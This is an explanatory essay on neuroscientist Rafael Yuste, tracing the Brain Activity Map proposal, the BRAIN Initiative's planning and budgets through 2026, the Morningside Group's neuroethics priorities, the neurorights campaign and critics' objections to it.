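In January 2008 Yuste told a small meeting at the Institute of Medicine in Washington that neuroscience needed a systematic programme to bring in physical scientists. By his own account, nothing came of the proposal.

Yuste tried again in September 2011 at Chicheley Hall, a country house in Buckinghamshire, England, where four foundations had gathered neuroscientists and nanoscientists to look for joint projects. He remembers 25 people attending; Columbia University's *BAM-BRAIN* page gives the number as 27. In the last session he proposed developing the technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. Several participants objected that this was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce an overwhelming amount of data.

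George Church, a Harvard geneticist and a pioneer of the Human Genome Project, was visibly annoyed. He replied that critics had said exactly the same about the genome, and that the project had finished early. This is a fair answer to people who call a project impossible, but the comparison is limited. A genome is more or less fixed, so everyone can agree when it has been fully sequenced. Brain activity changes from moment to moment, so recording "every spike from every neuron" has no clear end point until somebody decides whose brain to record, which part of it and for how long.

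That evening Yuste and Church drafted a white paper with Paul Alivisatos, Ralph Greenspan and Michael Roukes for a project they called the Brain Activity Map. It was meant to match the genome project in scale and develop tools to record and control every neuron in a circuit. The circuit could be the whole brain of a laboratory animal or one area of a patient's cortex.

Miyoung Chun of the Kavli Foundation advised the five scientists to send their proposal to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Tom Kalil, an official there and the son of two neuroscientists, liked the idea, and comments came back the same day. The group first visited the White House in December 2011. Over the following months they consulted more than a hundred experts at Kavli-sponsored workshops. In June 2012 the five scientists and Chun published the scientific case in *Neuron*.

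Yuste describes a meeting on 7 August 2012 as the turning point. NASA had just landed the Curiosity rover on Mars. Kalil pointed to a model of it on the table and asked why nobody could cure schizophrenia and what neuroscience was missing. After that, Yuste writes, the discussions were about how to do the project rather than whether to do it. President Obama mentioned the project in his State of the Union address in February 2013 and formally launched the BRAIN Initiative in April.

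Most of this account comes from Yuste, who had good reason to remember events favourably. William Newsome, a Stanford neuroscientist who was not one of the proposers, confirms the outline. In *The BRAIN Initiative*, a Stanford podcast episode, he told Weiler that the plan came out of a series of Kavli meetings and reached the President through contacts in the science policy office.

### Why others planned it

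Yuste writes that most of the scientists at the workshops signed on enthusiastically, but Newsome recalls that neuroscientists around the country heard the President's speech and had no idea what it referred to. He says they worried that the idea was hare-brained and that nobody had vetted it properly. Both accounts could be accurate, since a hundred experts are a small part of the field.

Francis Collins, then director of NIH, decided that his agency should lead and that a committee should first work out how to spend the money. He called Newsome in April 2013. Newsome suspected the work would be pointless, but Cori Bargmann of Rockefeller University persuaded him, and they chaired the committee together. Its roughly 18 members spent the summer hearing from scientists in different branches of the field. They submitted a first report in September and the final one, *BRAIN 2025*, in June 2014.

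Yuste found it "bittersweet" to be left behind. He explains that the leadership had to be open to everyone, and that there was no conflict of interest because the people who had proposed the programme no longer ran it. That is a good reason for an outside committee, but Newsome's account suggests that a more pressing one was many neuroscientists' distrust of a plan they had had no part in.

The committee kept the emphasis on tools for recording and controlling circuits. It also added maps of the brain's anatomy and molecules, a larger role for human neuroscience, and money for applying the new tools to particular scientific problems. It took no position on whether groups of neurons have properties that single neurons lack, the idea that had led Yuste to want the tools.

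### Observatories or a wish list?

Yuste soon became worried about the programme's direction. In *The New Century of the Brain*, Yuste and Church (2014) warned that it could turn into a "composite wish list" for neuroscience's many branches, merely adding to what individual laboratories were already doing. They argued that an instrument able to image the voltage of millions of neurons at once would need a large team of physicists, chemists, engineers and biologists working for years, so a collection of small grants might never produce it. Once built, it could be shared at a central facility, as astronomers share a telescope. The facility could also handle the data. They estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse's cortex would produce 300 terabytes an hour, even after compression.

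Yuste served on the National Eye Institute's council, which later sent him to the NIH committee that advises on the BRAIN Initiative. There he again argued for "Brain Observatories". He is particularly proud of the committee's unanimous decision to open NIH's BRAIN funding to researchers anywhere in the world. As of 2017 he had not applied for any of this funding himself, to avoid seeming self-serving.

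The BRAIN Initiative's money does not seem to have been spread too thinly, or to have merely supplemented individual laboratories. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025) reviewed the part of the programme that deals with circuits, which had committed about $1 billion by 2023. Small projects received $384 million and team projects $403 million. The large five-year team awards also produced more papers and citations per award than the small ones. The reviewers are NIH staff assessing their own programme, but the funding split is a matter of record.

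However, a team grant pays several laboratories to pursue a question they have chosen and, unlike an observatory, may leave no shared instrument for others to use when it ends. The large projects NIH now singles out for long-term support are an atlas of cell types, a programme to map connections, and a set of tools for reaching particular cells. Newsome also began his list of the decade's achievements with cell types. These projects are important, but Yuste and Church argued in 2014 that a map of connections is only a starting point, because biologists had had one for the roundworm's 302 neurons for almost thirty years and still could not explain how the worm feeds. These priorities suggest that Yuste was wrong to fear the programme would only fund small projects, but right that activity recording would have to compete with many other kinds of work.

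### How much of the goal has been met?

In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, Yuste said the programme's original slogan was to record all the activity of all neurons. He said that scientists had already done this in *Hydra* and zebrafish larvae, and had mapped the activity of over a million neurons in a mouse. Newsome was more cautious about a paper reporting a million neurons, saying "we'll see whether it's verified or not". A million is about 1.4% of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain.

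Researchers have come much closer to recording every neuron than to recording every spike. In 2013 Misha Ahrens, at HHMI's research campus in Virginia, recorded about 80% of the 100,000 neurons in a transparent larval zebrafish. Ahrens used calcium imaging, whose slow signal blurs spikes together, and the camera blurred them further because it took a picture only every second or so. Yuste and Church wanted to image voltage instead, partly because calcium imaging also cannot measure the signals that inhibit a neuron.

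It is also unclear how much credit the BRAIN Initiative deserves for the recordings in the two animals Yuste names. Ahrens's recording predates its first grants, and the *Hydra* recordings came from Yuste's own laboratory, which he says he was funding from other sources. Progress in larger brains is still remarkable. Newsome remembers recording two or three hundred cells in a year, one at a time. Laboratories can now record hundreds or thousands in a single experiment.

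### The budget in 2026

The programme spent roughly $4 billion on more than 1,500 projects in its first decade, by Weiler's count. Its annual budget combines a base amount that Congress votes each year with payments fixed in advance by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. In the 2017 essay Yuste welcomed the act as a guarantee of $1.5 billion. In 2023 he told an audience in Madrid that Congress had given the programme more under Trump than under Obama, and more again under Biden (Minerva, 2023), but the next budget was 40% smaller.

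| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and show how the guarantee backfired. When the Cures payment rose by $298 million in 2023, Congress cut base funding by $238 million. The payment fell the following year, as expected, but Congress did not restore the base funding.

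The 2026 figures come from The Transmitter, which reported them while the bill was pending. Congress passed it in early February 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's notice *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Most of the increase is the last Cures payment. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026 without a Cures payment, so if the base stayed level, $234 million would remain, about a third of the 2023 total. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked for $468 million, which would restore the base to its 2022 level, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

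### Spain and the later honours

Yuste has kept up his ties with Spain. Since 2019 he has held a research professorship from Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, and he spends several weeks a year at a physics centre in San Sebastián. In 2023 Minerva introduced him as director of the programme of Spain Neurotech, the country's national neurotechnology centre. This establishes that he had a role in planning the centre, but not that it had laboratories or staff then, or that he has directed it since.

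Yuste's later honours recognised both his public work and his science. He received the Eliasson Global Leadership Prize in 2018 for his public work, but biographies disagree about which part of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the prize was for leading the researchers behind the US and international BRAIN initiatives. Other accounts say it was for his work on the ethics of neurotechnology and artificial intelligence. The two overlapped. When he and Bargmann brought the world's large brain projects together alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2016, he was already trying to give the American one an ethical framework. In 2020 he received a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, with which the US Department of Defense funds basic research at universities.

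## How did the laboratory work lead to neuroethics?

In recent interviews Yuste has traced his campaign for neurorights to one day in the laboratory. He gives his fullest account in the online magazine Coda Story. When his team used a laser to reactivate the neurons that had responded to a pattern of bars, a trained mouse licked its spout even though the screen showed no bars. Yuste was "super happy" and began making plans. At home, he realised that people would be able to do the same to other people, and he didn't sleep that night.

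He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He told Colado (2025), in *Nos hallamos al comienzo de una revolución darwiniana de la neurociencia*, that he had been happy partly because the result supported his theory that the brain builds its own model of the world. It also gave researchers a way to study hallucinations, a symptom of schizophrenia, in an animal. In *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, an August 2026 interview with the Argentine newspaper La Prensa, he recalled fearing that someone else could use the techniques to turn people into puppets.

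### When did it happen?

Yuste told Falling Walls that the moment came in 2014. The interviews of November 2025 and August 2026 both date it to ten years earlier, which would mean 2015 or 2016. The Japan Times (2021) linked it to the behavioural study that the laboratory published in 2019.

The year 2014 looks too early for an experiment in which a mouse licked at an imaginary image. The laboratory had published a method for activating chosen neurons with two-photon light in 2012, but the mice in its 2016 experiment had no task to perform. In his *Cell* essay of November 2017, Yuste wrote that the group was "now testing" what ensembles do in behaviour. The journal received the behavioural paper in August 2018. If the 2014 date is right, the group waited four years to submit the result, and Yuste still described the question as open in 2017.

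Yuste may have merged two events. He told Falling Walls that in 2014 "we realized that we could precisely manipulate brain activity in mice", which fits the history of the methods and doesn't depend on the mice having licked. A first lick in 2015 or 2016 is also possible, since "now testing" could describe an experiment that had worked a few times and needed repeating, but no publication from those years confirms it.

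In the 2017 essay, Yuste presents the ethics work as one of his latest contributions to the BRAIN Initiative and does not describe an Oppenheimer moment. He was still telling the story that way in 2022, when he told Evans (2022), in *Histories of Violence*, that he became worried during the early discussions of the initiative because he saw that companies could adapt medical devices for general sale. He then joined its ethics council. Hond (2022), in *The Need to Protect the Data in Our Brains*, also begins the story with the 2011 proposal.

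Yuste's worry could have grown over several years and still included one very bad night. He had an obvious reason to leave an unpublished result out of an essay about a funding programme, and his silence is weak evidence in any case. When the mouse study came out in 2019, he had been campaigning for two years, yet he gave no warning when he told Columbia's Data Science Institute that it was the most exciting work from his laboratory in decades and that "we can play the piano" with ensembles. It is hard to accept that the mouse study started his concern, because by his own earlier account he was already concerned.

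Yuste also told Coda Story that the mice's behaviour was "identical" with and without the image. But when Carrillo-Reid and colleagues stimulated neurons with no image on the screen, the stimulation rarely recalled the whole ensemble, and the mice performed far worse when it recalled only part.

### From research guidelines to human rights

In 2016 Yuste and the bioethicist Sara Goering published an essay in *Cell* on the need for ethical guidelines in neurotechnology. They cited the Belmont Report, according to Martineau's Columbia press release, *Experts Call for Ethics Rules to Protect Privacy, Free Will*. A US national commission wrote that report in the 1970s to set out principles for research on human subjects. Under its principles, researchers must respect people's choices by getting informed consent, do good and avoid harm, and share the risks and benefits fairly. In 2017 Yuste noted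 that the report had led to protocols that protect research subjects. He hoped that scientific committees, with government and civil society taking part, could do the same for users of neurotechnology.

He and Goering then organised two workshops at Columbia's Morningside campus. At the May 2017 workshop, about 25 neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and AI engineers formed the Morningside Group, which included people from Google and from Kernel, a neurotechnology company. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) set out the group's conclusions in *Nature*, a week after Yuste's essay appeared in *Cell*. The group considered existing guidelines, including the Belmont Report, insufficient. Yuste later told Evans that medical ethics alone could not solve the problem. Its rules bind doctors and researchers, whereas a company selling headsets to the public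 is subject to the rules for consumer electronics.

The paper's four priorities are privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. On privacy, the group proposed that devices share no neural data unless the user explicitly agrees. They wanted governments to strictly regulate the sale of such data, much as US law has banned the sale of human organs since 1984. They also saw a weakness in any system of consent, because if enough people share their brain data, a company could combine it with internet searches and fitness records to make good guesses about those who refuse.

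The technical remedies they recommended only partly solve this. In federated learning, each user's device trains the algorithm on its own data and sends back only what the algorithm has learned, so the raw recordings stay on the device. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide each person's contribution. The usual definition requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a small ε means strong privacy. Both methods protect the people who contribute data, but a company can still apply a pattern it learned from volunteers to everybody else.

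On agency and identity, the group cited the real case of a man who had used a brain stimulator for seven years to treat depression and began to wonder whether his behaviour towards others came from the device, the illness or himself. "It blurs to the point where I'm not sure … frankly, who I am," he told researchers. The paper opens with an imaginary case, in which a paralysed man is annoyed with the research team and his brain-controlled robotic hand then crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for a malfunction but wonders whether his annoyance caused it. Such cases would be harder to judge if software completed a movement from the first sign of an intention, as a phone completes a word.

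The group feared that mental augmentation would start an arms race between people and between armies. They wanted international limits but warned that outright bans could drive the technology underground. They proposed strict regulation of military uses, citing the 1925 treaty against chemical and biological weapons as a precedent. To counter bias, they asked that the people most likely to use a device, especially those already marginalised, help design it.

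The group recommended adding "neurorights" to international treaties. Because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not legally binding, they also wanted a new convention listing prohibited uses, with a United Nations working group to check compliance. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno had already proposed new rights of this kind earlier in 2017, and Universidad Externado de Colombia's *ABC de los neuroderechos* (2021) credits them with the idea.

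### The five rights and the foundation

The four priorities later became five rights, mainly because Yuste and his colleagues split agency and identity in two.

| Neuroright | What it would guarantee |
|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Nobody decodes or uses a person's brain activity without consent |
| Personal identity | Nobody uses neurotechnology to alter a person's sense of self |
| Free will | People make their own decisions, without outside control through neurotechnology |
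| Fair access to augmentation | Everybody has equal access to technology that enhances mental abilities |
| Protection from bias | Nobody discriminates against a person on the basis of brain data |

Some of these definitions are still unsettled. In 2017 the concern about bias was that algorithms trained on skewed data would treat some groups unfairly. Hond describes the corresponding right as protection from discrimination based on brain data, and in Coda Story Yuste extends it to cover interference with mental activity. Laws against these three problems would look quite different from one another.

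Yuste told Colado that, from a certain point of view, mostly unconscious brain processes determine our decisions. He still counts the decisions as ours because nobody imposes them from outside. On that view, the right to free will doesn't depend on solving the philosophical problem, since it only has to forbid outside control. But advertising and persuasion also influence decisions from outside, so a court would need to know how influence through a device is different.

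To promote these rights, Yuste founded the Neurorights Foundation with Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer in Washington who has represented political prisoners. Genser became convinced after one conversation with Yuste that neurotechnology would be a major human rights problem. Falling Walls dates the foundation to 2022, but Hond credits it with advising Chile on a constitutional amendment that passed in 2021, so the work must have started earlier.

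### The physicists of Pupin Hall

Yuste's other model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. His office overlooks Pupin Hall, where Columbia physicists did some of the early work. He told Hond that the people who built the bomb were the first to argue for controls on atomic energy, and he believes neuroscientists have the same duty.

Yuste told Evans that the first atomic reactor was in Pupin Hall, but the first one to sustain a chain reaction was in Chicago. He also said that the physicists' advocacy led the United Nations to establish the Atomic Energy Commission in Vienna. That commission dates from 1946 and failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons, while the agency in Vienna is a different body, founded in 1957.

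Still, the bomb is a useful comparison for the duty to speak early, though less useful as a guide to regulation. Building a bomb takes rare materials and huge plants, which inspectors can look for, while a company can sell a brain-reading headband online. Yuste seems to recognise the difference, since he told Evans that for now he was more worried about big corporations than armies.

### What AI adds

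AI matters to Yuste's argument mainly because a recording of brain activity means little until somebody can interpret it. To train a decoder, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person looks at known pictures or tries to say known words. An algorithm learns which patterns of activity go with which picture or word, then guesses the picture or word from new activity. Better algorithms can extract more from the same recording, including one that a user handed over years earlier.

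The 2017 paper also linked bias in AI to neurotechnology. It cited an investigation which found that algorithms used by US law enforcement wrongly predicted that black defendants were more likely to reoffend than white defendants with similar records. A neural device that relies on machine learning could have a similar bias built in. The paper acknowledged that defining fairness mathematically is very difficult.

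Yuste's most speculative concern is about hybrid minds. In Coda Story he imagines people doing part of their thinking on devices connected to their brains, including the mental equivalent of a web search. He told Hond that this could split humanity into "two species: augmented and non-augmented". The right of fair access is meant to prevent such a split, but it would not help people who prefer not to be augmented. Yuste told Evans that once the technology arrives, everyone will have to use it or risk becoming a second class of citizen.

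In 2025 he was more concerned with privacy. He told Colado that AI and neurotechnology together can now decipher words, images, emotions and even facial gestures. He called mental privacy the most urgent problem because companies were starting to sell portable devices without any regulation. Fundación para el Periodismo's *Rafael Yuste advierte sobre la manipulación cerebral* also reports his prediction that anyone will eventually be able to buy a device and decode brain activity with generative AI. In the 2026 La Prensa interview he returned to manipulation and the comparison with atomic energy, arguing that the law must guard against the misuse of scientific advances.

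### Laws and objections

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Colado reports that by November 2025 the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul and the US states of California, Colorado, Montana and Connecticut had also adopted protections. Genser says the foundation worked with Colorado on its law, which adds neural data to the sensitive data covered by the state's privacy act. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The foundation also surveyed 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. Yuste says all of them take users' neural data and most sell it to third parties.

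Critics of the campaign argue that existing rights already protect against the danger. International law protects freedom of thought and privacy, and Elizalde Carranza (2025), in *Reflexiones sobre el potencial de protección internacional de los derechos humanos*, examines how far such rights could extend. Tech Policy Press points out that most countries, with the notable exception of the United States, have data protection laws, and many of their requirements seem to apply to consumer neurotechnology. Yuste told Colado that the critics' objection came from ignorance. The foundation had analysed the international treaties and found neurorights poorly protected, and he thought it unprofessional to claim that the law never needs to change.

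Old treaties can leave gaps, but not every gap needs a new human right. In Genser's example, neural data fell outside US state privacy laws because they did not class it as biometric, genetic or biological information. Colorado closed that gap by amending an ordinary statute. The case for a new right is stronger for identity and free will, which data protection laws were not written to cover.

Another objection is that a result in mice doesn't carry over to people. Yuste told The Japan Times that his team could do "tomorrow with a human for sure" what it can do today with an animal. But the Columbia mice had viruses injected into their brains and a window in the skull. They ran on a treadmill with their heads fixed under a microscope whose light reaches only about a millimetre into tissue. Luis Carrillo-Reid, who led the experiment, said in 2019 that the methods were still far from use in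 patients. Genser agrees that implanting images in a human brain is "still far off". In *La ilusión de los fotones*, López-Ibor (2026) calls the search for the circuits of thought and their on/off switch neurology's oldest illusion.

Yuste conceded to Evans that technology for reading the brain is far ahead of technology for manipulating it. He argues more convincingly that manipulation does not need the precision of the mouse experiment. Doctors already stimulate patients' brains to treat Parkinson's disease and depression, and some patients report that they no longer feel like themselves. This evidence supports rules for implants now, though it doesn't show that anybody will soon control a person like a puppet.

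Thought is also much harder to decode than movement. When a patient tries to move a hand, researchers know what the patient is attempting and where in the brain to look, so they can easily check the decoder's output. They can't check it this way for a private thought. In 2017 the Morningside Group described reading thoughts from brain scans as rudimentary, good enough to tell whether somebody was thinking of a person or a car.

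Yuste answers by citing progress since then. He told Evans that Stanford colleagues had decoded speech in paralysed patients at about 20 words a minute with 95% accuracy. Those figures are close to the results of a 2021 Stanford experiment in which a paralysed man imagined writing letters by hand, so the computer was reading attempted movements. Speech implants have also mostly worked by reading attempts to speak. They help patients remarkably, but they are poor evidence that a headband can read silent thoughts. Still, mental privacy can be at risk without full mind-reading. As the 2017 paper noted, an advertiser would benefit just from knowing when a person is paying attention.

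The most difficult objection for Yuste is that the law should govern what people do with data, whatever its source. The Transmitter published an essay in October 2026 titled *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, also want protection against inferences about people's mental and health states across all technologies. Thomas Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in rules that don't single them out, but the argument is sound. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) lists eye tracking, heart rate monitors and facial analysis as sources of what UNESCO calls "indirect neural data". A law that covers only signals from the nervous system would miss all of these.

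Yuste's own work supports the critics here. The 2017 paper reported that typing patterns can help diagnose Parkinson's disease early and that a phone's record of its owner's movements can reveal early signs of Alzheimer's. Social networks use no brain device, yet Yuste told Colado that they exploit people's sensitivity to novelty, probably through the same mechanisms the brain uses to update its model of the world.

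Yuste treats brain data separately because the brain, as he told Evans, "is not just another organ" but generates the whole of our mental life. The legal philosopher Pablo de Lora is sceptical. In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (2026), he asks whether neural data can be traced to an individual as DNA can. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, describes neural data as often more sensitive and harder to anonymise than other health information. That is a reason for strong protection, though other data can be just as revealing. Laws based on the source of data have one practical advantage, which is that a regulator can easily establish that a headset records brain signals but would find it much harder to prove what a company has inferred from them. Such laws could work as a first safeguard, with rules on inference to cover the phones and cameras they leave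 out.
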